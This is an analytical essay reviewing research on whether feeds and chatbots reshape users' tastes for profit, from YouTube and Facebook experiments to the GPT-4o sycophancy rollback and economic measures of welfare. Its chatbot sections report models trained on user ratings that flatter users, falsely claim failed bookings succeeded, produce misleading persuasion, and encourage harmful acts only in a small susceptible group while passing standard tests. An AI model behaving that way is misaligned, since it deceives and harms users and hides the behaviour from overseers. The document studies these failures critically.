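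In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. The "balanced" version offered two videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and two on the other side. The "slanted" version offered three on the same side and one on the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The researchers surveyed people roughly a week before the session and again right after it.

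Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. They raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Picking videos at random would have shifted the share by about 12 points, because more of the recommended videos came from one side. The change in viewing was therefore no larger than the change in recommendations would produce without any change in taste. People did choose videos from their own side somewhat more often than they would have by chance, but they did so with or without the slant.

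Slanted recommendations hardly changed people's attitudes. In one of the three experiments, they made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Nearly all the other effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The first video had a larger effect. Moderates who started with a conservative video differed in attitude from those who started with a liberal one by two or three times the smallest detectable effect of the algorithm. The experiments could therefore detect changes in opinion, but the recommendations produced few.

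Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's actual recommendations led from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones, so they had to construct the increasingly extreme sequences for the fourth experiment themselves. They collected the recommendations after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and they say earlier versions may have had radicalizing effects.

For the third premise, the obvious weakness is the short exposure. Twenty-three minutes is long for this kind of research (the median in the experiments Liu and colleagues reviewed was 101 seconds), but people who worry about recommenders don't think a taste forms in one sitting. The site also offered everyone the same preset slant and didn't learn from their reactions over many sessions. The experiment therefore tests the effect of slanted recommendations, but not the effect of a platform adapting to each viewer.

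### Tastes outside politics

There is little evidence on ordinary tastes in music, films or short videos. Political attitudes attract more research, and platforms can measure consumption so easily that they have little reason to ask people what they have come to like. In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, the effects of small cues about what other people had chosen could accumulate and turn songs into hits arbitrarily, but a song's popularity doesn't show whether anyone's taste changed. Research on whether recommenders make consumption more or less diverse is similarly uncertain. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) review this work in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* and conclude that the outcome depends heavily on the algorithm's design.

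Luo and colleagues ran their own experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In the spring of 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For one week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform slightly raised the scores of these videos for a random 10% of its users, until each user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

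The campaign backfired. During that week, late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use was 2.18% higher among users assigned to the boost. Total use remained about 1% higher for six weeks after the boost ended, and late-night use was 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Only 18.5% of users assigned to the boost had received a reminder. If the whole effect came through these videos, users who received one because of the boost nearly doubled their late-night use after a single video that generally ran for less than 30 seconds.

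Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender learning about tastes people already had, not to a change in those tastes. In their account, it had been showing some people too little celebrity content, so it had little data on whether they liked it. The boost produced new reactions, which the system used to update its estimate of what these people liked. After the campaign, it showed them more from related categories and chose videos that suited them better.

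The pattern of recommendations partly supports this account. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos gained the most, and people became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost all categories. If the reminders had worked like advertisements for celebrities, the increase in watching recommended videos should have been concentrated in celebrity-related content. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change.

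Other details fit Luo and colleagues' theory less well. Celebrity videos rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06% of recommendations during the campaign, and games, which gained the most, rose from 3.92% to 4.07%. Changes this small seem unlikely to explain such a large increase in viewing, so most of the increase would have to come from better choices within each category, which the researchers didn't observe directly. They also report that celebrity recommendations grew most among people who had previously received a moderate number of them, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance.

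The experiment randomized exposure and followed people for two months, a stronger design than most. But the platform never removed the recommender, so after the first week the two groups had different feeds as well as different experiences. Viewing records alone also can't distinguish a new taste from a habit or from an existing taste that someone has just discovered. Moving a sample of both groups to fresh accounts after eight weeks would have helped by removing the difference in feeds.

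### How much the null results rule out

The Meta and YouTube experiments have persuaded some researchers that recommenders have limited effects. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, wrote that the Meta findings show the limits of changing news-feed algorithms to reduce polarization. It is reasonable to expect small effects, because political news is a small fraction of what people see on Facebook, and Facebook is only part of what they see overall. Persuasion is also difficult, particularly in the last weeks of a bitter election, when most people have made up their minds.

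Three months may be too short for effects to appear, an explanation that Iyer lists among those the Meta researchers offered. It fits some outcomes better than others. Gauthier and colleagues found that views on current issues shifted within seven weeks but partisanship did not, and the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deep political identities may take much longer to shift. But any null result can be explained this way. The explanation would be more convincing if effects grew over the course of an experiment, and there is little evidence that they do.

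A better reply, from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, is that the experiment by Guess and colleagues can't capture changes in what people post, which affect everyone at once. Suppose ranking by engagement rewards angry posts, so politicians and commentators write angrier ones, and everyone on the platform becomes five points more hostile to the other party. Users who move to a chronological feed still see the same angry authors, so researchers comparing them with the control group would find no difference and miss the five-point increase. To detect it, they would have to randomize whole communities or countries. People on the chronological feed in the experiment also saw posts from friends whose own feeds were still ranked.

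Who controls the research is also somewhat disputed. Michael Wagner, whom the project asked to assess its independence, called the Meta studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda. Gauthier and Piccardi worked without X's cooperation. For Gauthier and colleagues, this meant a smaller sample and, for most participants, relying on their own reports of which feed they had used. The Meta studies and the X study still agree about what happens when people turn a ranked feed off, so these concerns are not a good reason to dismiss either set of results.

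The outcomes these surveys measure are a bigger limitation for the extraction argument. A platform that wanted more viewing would gain from making users want its content more, but it has no obvious use for making them feel colder towards Democrats or Republicans. The outrage viewer could come to find cooking shows dull while his opinion of both parties stayed the same, and most of these surveys would record no effect. Someone could also change their mind about Ukraine without wanting to watch any more or less about it. Political attitudes are at best a rough stand-in for the preferences in the third premise, so neither null nor positive results on attitudes settle whether that premise is true.

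The null results indicate that changing the ranking on Facebook or Instagram for three months doesn't substantially change the average adult's politics, and that a slanted set of YouTube videos doesn't radicalize most people in an evening. Anyone who claims that feeds profoundly change their users quickly and on a large scale has to explain these results. They are all consistent, however, with a slow change in what people enjoy.

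### Influence and incentive

Even a clear change in users' tastes wouldn't show that a system had learned to cause it because it was rewarded for doing so. In most of these experiments, the system couldn't have learned this, because people decided how the recommendations would change. Liu and colleagues set the slant of their recommendations by hand, Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to move, and the short-video platform added a fixed bonus to its celebrity clips.

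X's feed is the exception, since Gauthier and colleagues tested it as the company ran it. People who switched to it became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and more conservative. These two effects may not be connected, because a feed that was better at finding popular posts would also raise engagement. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. The conservative shift could be a side effect of which posts were popular at the time, or it could reflect the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, which Gauthier and colleagues say the results may depend on. Musk's ownership probably isn't the whole explanation, because an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

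Slanted recommendations don't always raise engagement, either. In one of Liu's experiments, moderates who had started with a liberal video stayed on the site 7.3 minutes longer when recommendations were slanted. In another, moderates who had started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner. A system designed to maximize viewing time could therefore slant recommendations for some viewers and balance them for others, without needing to change what anyone wanted.

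The short-video experiment comes closest to showing that a recommender can learn to increase engagement by changing its users. The recommender was trained on data from a campaign that told people to go to bed, and the updated version kept them up later. But if Luo and colleagues are right, the system learned what people already liked, which is ordinary prediction. To show that a recommender had learned to steer users' tastes, a platform would have to randomize what the recommender is rewarded for. It could reward one version for engagement today and another for total engagement over six months, then move both groups of users to the same feed. If the second group's tastes had changed more, and that group then used the shared feed more, the change in tastes would probably have increased engagement. Facebook has already run a notification test for a year, so six months is not too long for such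 an experiment.

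## Chatbots tuned for approval and return visits

In 2023, Chai Research, which makes a chatbot app, ran something close to the first half of that experiment. It gave separate groups of new users chatbots with different rewards and counted how many were still using the app a month later. It didn't measure whether the users' tastes had changed.

### From a rating to a reply

A company building a chatbot first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it on examples of good replies, and then trains it to write replies that people rate highly. Users and paid raters can score only a tiny fraction of what the chatbot writes, so the company trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict the score a reply would get. The chatbot replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If people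 give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes the reply less accurate or the advice worse.

Companies usually combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal matters as much as it does in a feed's formula. In this invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that will lose money.

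| Reply | Main signal | User-feedback signal | Total with feedback at 20% | Total with feedback at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the losses | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The main signal always favours the honest reply, but training favours praise once user feedback has more than a third of the weight.

User approval also influences which versions OpenAI releases. The company tries each promising version on a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired replies, and how they use the product.

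A chatbot can write flattery for a particular user, whereas a feed can only show flattering things that other people have already posted. The chatbot also has much better information than a feed gets from swipes and pauses, because users explain their situation, such as a quarrel with a sister, in their own words. Because the conversation is private, friends don't see bad advice and can't object to it, and outside researchers can't collect the replies as they collected posts from X. Some chatbots keep notes on the user between conversations, and OpenAI has seen cases where this memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a general effect. However, users can tell a chatbot to be blunt, a form of control that most feeds don't offer.

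### A companion app that trained for longer chats

Chai's app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain how the company made them more engaging. They started with a small language model and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a reward model on labels from the app's logs instead of paying raters. One label recorded whether the user kept talking after a reply, and another recorded whether the user pressed the button for a different reply. For each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the reward model picked the one with the best predicted reaction.

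Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none, each on its own group of new users, for 30 days.

| Reward model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes in retention are relative to the comparison group and have a margin of about 4.5 points. The reward that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention, so a company that wanted retention but looked only at conversation length would have picked the wrong version. Star ratings were even less useful. About 84% of rated replies got the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

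All three reward models were close to myopic because they predicted only how the user would react over the next message or two. But the company judged the models by whether users came back a month later, which made its test an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues warned about.

The month-long gain probably didn't come from changed tastes. The chatbot was crude by later standards, and people may have stayed because the selected replies were less dull. Irvine and colleagues treated retention as the goal and did not report whether users were happier, lonelier or sleeping less. They claim in the abstract that conversations were up to 70% longer, but none of their tables shows a gain that large. The paper, written largely by the company's own staff, also has placeholders where some numbers should be.

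### Learning which users to manipulate

Chai's reward model improved an average across users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a few users reward replies that harm them. The researchers started with a safety-trained model, had it talk to simulated users, and repeatedly trained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

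In the first tests, harmful behavior could win the approval of every simulated user. Within a few rounds of training, a therapy chatbot encouraged users to take drugs or steal when they said they wanted to. A booking assistant told users it had booked their tickets when its booking tool had failed. On political questions, the chatbot agreed with users' views, however extreme.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and described them in the background text as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still treated the two groups differently when the text no longer called the susceptible users gullible.

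Training on user ratings can teach a chatbot to treat a small group of users differently. Suppose 20 users out of 1,000 give a thumbs-up for encouragement and a thumbs-down for good advice, while the other 980 do the opposite. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, giving everyone good advice scores 960 points, and giving everyone encouragement scores −960. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it rewards scores 1,000. The extra 40 points are a small gain for the company, but training will favor the behavior that earns them if nothing else in the reward opposes it.

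This kind of targeting is hard to detect. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved test scores but did little to stop the behaviour in the therapy setting. Williams and colleagues also had another model filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets, but it began talking users out of the trip instead.

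All of this happened with simulated users whom the researchers had written to reward bad behaviour, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans had written theirs to be polarized by opposing views. The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit susceptible users if they exist and give this kind of feedback, but it can't show how many real people do. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2% result makes this number less important, since a small minority would be enough. That seems right but incomplete, because a real company's reward also includes signals for safety and accuracy, which could easily outweigh 40 points in 1,000.

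The result also complicates the link between steering and long horizons. In the therapy setting, the chatbot had only one reply in which to earn its rating, and harmful behaviour still emerged. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, which they attributed to unstable training. The recommender in the earlier examples had to give up engagement now to change a person's preferences and gain more later, while a chatbot can be rewarded for flattery immediately. A chatbot can therefore cause harm without shifting preferences, as in the therapy setting, where the users already wanted the drugs.

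### Messages that compete for an audience

Competition between companies might make chatbots less sycophantic or more so. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a simple form of competition, in which an audience chooses between two messages. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared each pair of messages, and training reinforced the one most of them preferred. In the variant shown below, the models also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave. Another model then checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

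| Model and task | Contests won against its original version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

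El and Zou report in their abstract that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%. This figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's rate fell in the same task. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%.

Misleading claims increased in five of the six rows, despite instructions to the models to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But the models may not have won the contests because of the false claims. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while winning barely more than half the time. El and Zou also showed 925 pairs of Llama's product descriptions to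 real people, who preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time. So the gain in appeal carried over to people in that task, but they may have liked the new descriptions for their style.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented real case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

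The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, as happens in the business-plan example when the weight on feedback goes from 20% to 40%. That assessment was early, and OpenAI didn't publish the weights or an experiment that isolated the ratings, so the exact cause remains uncertain.

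OpenAI's decision to launch the new model is clearer evidence. Its standard tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' approval. It later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

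The episode confirms that a major chatbot company rewarded approval both in training and in choosing what to release. It's much weaker evidence that flattery was profitable. OpenAI published no figures on retention or revenue, and it withdrew the update within days under public criticism. If both users and the company were worse off, the update was a mistake rather than extraction. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

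### Advice about a quarrel

Ratings would do little harm if people could recognize flattery and mark it down. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with advice about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 chatbot models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. This part of the research dates from March to August 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

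They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of a supportive reply compared with a critical one, measured on scales from 1 to 7.

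| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair covered apologizing, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Cheng and colleagues added the second experiment after the first version of the study. It reused the machine-like replies with new participants, so it was partly a replication, and its effects were 25 to 29% smaller.

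People also rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chat they said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Telling people a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its influence on their judgment. Many described the supportive chatbot as objective or honest. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would make it more sycophantic, which is the feedback loop Cheng and colleagues warn about.

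However, this comparison may overstate the effect of flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report that they instructed one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The reported differences imply that people rated how much they were in the right at about 5.2 on average with the supportive chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. Because nobody talked to a neutral chatbot, or to none, the study can't show how much of this difference came from flattery. If people would have answered 5.2 anyway, all of it came from criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that people often took neutral replies as support.

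No outsider judged the real conflicts in the live chat, either. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some of the people who felt justified may have been justified, and apologizing may not always have been better. When someone does owe an apology, part of the harm from bad advice falls on the person who never gets the apology, but the extraction argument is about the user's own loss.

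These experiments show changes in beliefs and intentions after one conversation. Participants' wish to use a chatbot again may only be a reaction to pleasant service rather than a change in preferences. The researchers did not measure preference shifts, such as a growing distaste for friends who disagree.

### A month of conversation

Longer use gives users' tastes more time to change. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week randomized trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or roughly 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

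People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialize less. The researchers assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants largely chose how much to talk, so loneliness may have led to more chatting rather than the reverse. The researchers note that some people use chatbots to cope with loneliness or to replace other support, and that the effects can depend on personality and on how sociable people already are. An experiment that randomly limited daily use would better separate the two explanations.

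In 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues studied relationship-seeking chatbots, which act as though they want a bond with the user. In this research, how much people want the system can differ from how much they benefit from it. Suppose someone spends each evening with a companion chatbot, then rates their mood and how much they look forward to the next session. If their mood rating falls from 7 to 5 over a month while their anticipation rises from 5 to 7, a company that measured only return visits would count this as a success.

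A person who wants to use the chatbot more could have developed a new taste for it or, as with the outrage viewer's clips, only a habit, perhaps one triggered by being alone in the evening. A researcher could test which it is by taking the chatbot away for a few weeks, then offering the person a choice between it and a phone call with a friend. In either case, it would be worrying if the person wanted the chatbot without benefiting from it.

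### Who pays for the next message

A feed's operator earns more when people scroll more. But a chatbot company that charges a flat monthly price profits most from subscribers who keep paying and hardly use the service, because it has to pay for the computing power behind each reply. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent. A subscriber who gets 300 replies leaves it $17, and one who gets 1,500 leaves it $5.

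Flattery can still be profitable under a subscription, because subscribers have to renew. If more agreeable replies raised the chance of renewal from 90% to 92%, they would bring in an average of 40 cents more per subscriber per month. They would be profitable even if they also led to 20 more replies, costing 20 cents. So a subscription rewards a company for making people want to keep the service, but not for making them use it for hours. Free users who see no ads cost the company money with every message, and are worthwhile only if they later subscribe or help the company in some other way.

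Advertising can make extra replies profitable. If ads bring in two cents per reply, those 20 extra replies earn the company 20 cents after costs instead of losing it 20 cents. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). At launch, users could avoid the ads by paying for a higher plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day, a choice that reflects what free messages cost OpenAI. By the end of August, OpenAI reported ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, which is about what Meta earns from advertising in a day and a half.

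Other companies use conversations to sell ads too. Ji and colleagues report that Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalize ads across its apps, and Microsoft uses signals from conversations to make the ads in Copilot more relevant. Google uses the question and the answer to place ads in its AI search summaries. OpenAI also matches ads to the conversation but says they don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, advertising gives OpenAI a reason to want more conversation but doesn't directly distort what ChatGPT recommends.

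Ji and colleagues model how a monopoly chatbot company would combine ads with subscriptions. In the model, ads make the service less useful, for example because users trust it less or tell it less about themselves. But a better service also makes the ads more valuable, so the company may offer useful service to people who would otherwise get none, and some of them gain. However, when the company offers plans with some ads between the free and ad-free ones, it makes those middle plans worse than it would without advertising. Premium subscribers then have a poorer alternative to switch to, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. The model holds users' tastes fixed, so this price increase doesn't depend on changing what they want. In some settings, a moderate limit on advertising is better for users overall than either no limit or a ban.

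In the model, the company can't train the chatbot to be more engaging, so the model doesn't show whether advertising would lead to more sycophancy. That depends on what the company rewards. Chai's researchers openly aimed for longer conversations and higher retention. OpenAI says its goal is for ChatGPT to help people explore ideas, make decisions and imagine possibilities, but it also looks at usage patterns in its A/B tests. Its detailed account of its training and testing dates from May 2025, nine months before the ads, and doesn't give the weight of each signal. An outsider can't tell from it how much usage counted then, or whether it has counted for more since each message began to earn money.

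## Counting gains and losses when preferences change

Even if OpenAI published the weight of every signal, an outsider would still need a way to count what users gain and lose. Economists usually start from what a person would pay for a product, but this measure is hard to use when the product may have changed that amount.

### What surplus means

User surplus is the value someone gets from a service minus the value of the money, time and attention they spend on it. Platform surplus is the revenue the company earns from that person minus the cost of serving them. Total surplus is the sum of the two.

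A change creates value if total surplus rises and destroys value if it falls. It transfers value if one side gains what the other loses. Many changes transfer some value and also create or destroy some. If a user loses $10 and the platform gains $4, then $4 has moved to the platform and $6 has been destroyed. If the platform gains $12 instead, total surplus has risen by $2, but this is still extraction, because the user is worse off and the platform is better off.

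In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff uses "behavioral surplus" to mean data that companies don't need for improving their services. A company can collect this data without making its users worse off. Zuboff told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that companies unilaterally claim private experience as raw material. Someone could share that objection without believing that any user had lost money.

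Excess payoff is different again, because an optimizer can earn it without the other player losing anything, as happened in the 1,000-round game.

### Thirty minutes a day, in cents

Suppose the viewer from the earlier example, who watches 30 minutes a day before steering and 45 afterwards, also switches from documentaries to outrage videos. Each minute of viewing takes time worth 2 cents to them and earns the platform 1 cent. With their old taste, they value a minute of documentaries at 3 cents and a minute of outrage videos at 1 cent. Their new taste reverses these values.

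Before steering, the viewer and the platform each gain 1 cent a minute, or 30 cents a day. After steering, the platform earns 45 cents a day. The viewer's gain or loss depends on whether we value the videos by the viewer's taste before or after steering.

| Taste used to value the videos | Viewer before | Viewer after | Viewer's change | Platform's change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
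| Old taste throughout | +30 | −45 | −75 | +15 | −60 |
| New taste throughout | −30 | +45 | +75 | +15 | +90 |
| The taste the viewer had at the time | +30 | +45 | +15 | +15 | +30 |

Judged by the old taste, the viewer loses 75 cents a day. The platform gains 15 of those cents, and nobody gets the other 60. Judged by the new taste, both sides gain, and the viewer's gain comes from being steered away from documentaries that weren't worth their time. The last row switches tastes halfway through, so using it means assuming that a cent's worth of enjoyment matters equally whichever taste produced it. The minutes and the revenue are the same in all three rows, so we can't choose between the rows by measuring either more accurately.

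The table also leaves out the 20 days of steering, when the viewer watched only 20 minutes a day. If half of that was documentaries and half outrage, their values cancelled out when judged by the old taste, and the viewer gave up 30 cents a day, or $6 in total. Even with the last row's gain of 15 cents a day, the viewer needs another 40 days to make up the $6 and breaks even on day 60, while the platform pulls ahead on day 34.

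### Earlier preferences

The best reason to use the old taste is that the platform had no part in forming it. John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar argument about consumer goods in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). He imagined a man whom demons attack each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. The man has every reason to look for these goods. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirs them up, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith added, in a passage Michael Lipton quotes in *The Mythology of Affluence*, that a want can't be urgent if someone has to contrive it, least of all if that someone is the producer who satisfies it.

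Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that most wants come from outside us, but denied that this makes them unimportant. Hardly anyone would want novels if nobody wrote them, but we don't conclude from this that literature is worthless. He also argued that a producer can influence people's tastes but can't determine them, because each is only one influence among many.

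Hayek's point about literature seems to me a good answer to Galbraith's general claim. It also implies that the jazz listener's new taste isn't worthless just because she got it from a playlist. His point about influence is weaker when applied to a platform that can test thousands of variations on its users. But even if a company created a want, the person who acquired it isn't necessarily worse off.

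Earlier preferences can also be bad. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences would encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them. Bob, in the earlier example, became a conspiracy theorist. If he had started out as one, the same standard would favour keeping him that way, and the system might even have to convert him back if he changed his mind.

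This benchmark also does not always protect people from being changed. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would urge him to become one. In the example, he then hates the life, and the assistant keeps him in it because he originally wanted it.

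### Later preferences

The best argument for judging by the new taste is that people often understand an activity better after trying it. The jazz listener now hears things in the music that she couldn't hear before, and she is the one who will be listening to her playlists.

But any change in preferences passes this test if it is thorough enough. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that it can satisfy her more easily by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging better habits. She ends up content with her diet, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

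Judging by the new taste has a related problem, which is that a platform can make its steering look better just by spoiling what people used to enjoy. Suppose steering had raised the value of outrage to 3 cents a minute and left documentaries at 3 cents. By the new taste, the viewer would have gone from 30 cents a day to 45, a gain of 15. In the table the gain is 75 cents, and the extra 60 come entirely from the viewer's loss of interest in documentaries.

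In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) studied advertising that changes tastes. They found that sellers advertise too much, even when welfare is judged by people's tastes after the advertising and includes sellers' profits. This happens because advertising raises the price buyers pay. In a hypothetical example, a campaign lets a monopolist charge 10 cents more on 1,000 units, sell a few extra units, and earn $60 more profit after paying for the ads. Buyers pay $100 more for the original 1,000 units and gain almost nothing on the extra ones, which they value at roughly the price. The campaign is profitable even though it reduces total surplus by about $40.

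Carl Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare: Comment*, replied that this analysis fails when there is more than one consumer, because advertising can also move goods to the people who value them most under the new tastes. If a campaign makes Ben want a jacket more than Ann does, and he buys the one she would have bought, the analysis misses that gain. Both sides judge welfare by the new tastes, and even by that standard, which is favorable to advertising, a profitable campaign can be harmful.

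A platform with a free feed can show more ads instead of raising a price. Suppose it does this once the viewer is hooked, and each minute now costs them 2.5 cents in time and annoyance. They gain 22.5 cents a day, judged by their new taste, which is less than the 30 cents they gained from documentaries, judged by their old taste.

### One taste that never changes

In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, Becker and Murphy (1993) tried to avoid choosing between a person's tastes before and after advertising. They treated an ad as a good that goes with the product, as milk goes with coffee. Someone can want coffee more when there is milk in the house without any change in taste. Similarly, an ad can make someone want a product more while their underlying preferences, which cover combinations of products and ads, stay the same.

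For the viewer, this means that outrage videos after weeks of exposure are a different good from outrage videos without it. We would count 30 cents before and 45 after, as in the last row of the table, then add the value of the exposure itself, which can be negative. Tyler Cowen notes in *Did Gary Becker prove that advertising is informative?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that ads in this theory can be bad for consumers, in which case advertisers pay people to watch them.

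The economist John Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on Advertising*, turns this into a test. An ad is a good if people would pay to see it and a bad if they have to be paid or forced to watch. He concludes that most of what we call advertising is a bad. He adds that an ad can complement a product by making people discontented with what they already own, which is close to what happened to the viewer's documentaries.

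The test is good but hard to run on a feed, because the steering comes mixed with videos the viewer wants. A platform could offer an unsteered version for a small fee and see who pays. But the result could depend on when viewers choose, since they would go by their old tastes before the steering and might go by their new ones afterwards. With Becker and Murphy's theory, we can describe a viewer with a single set of preferences, but we would still have to decide when to offer the choice.

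### Requiring both tastes to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't require us to choose which of a person's preferences to count. They call a system "unambiguously desirable" if, under every set of preferences the person could come to have, they would rate it at least as highly as having no system. This allows some influence but never leaves the person worse off by any of those preferences. A language course passes, for example, if it is worthwhile both to the beginner who dreads grammar and to the fluent speaker they become.

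The steered viewer fails this test because, judged by their old taste, they lose 45 cents a day compared with not using the app. The jazz listener may fail it too. If jazz once bored her enough to be a waste of time, a feed that is now half jazz could be worse than no feed, judged by her old taste, even though most people would see no harm in the change.

The standard also lets preferences that a person never acquires rule out a policy. A news service that helps Bob recognize false claims might be excellent by his present preferences, but the conspiracy theorist he could have become would object to it. In several of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. A lack of agreement is therefore weak evidence of a loss, even though agreement is convincing evidence of a gain.

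### What people want to want

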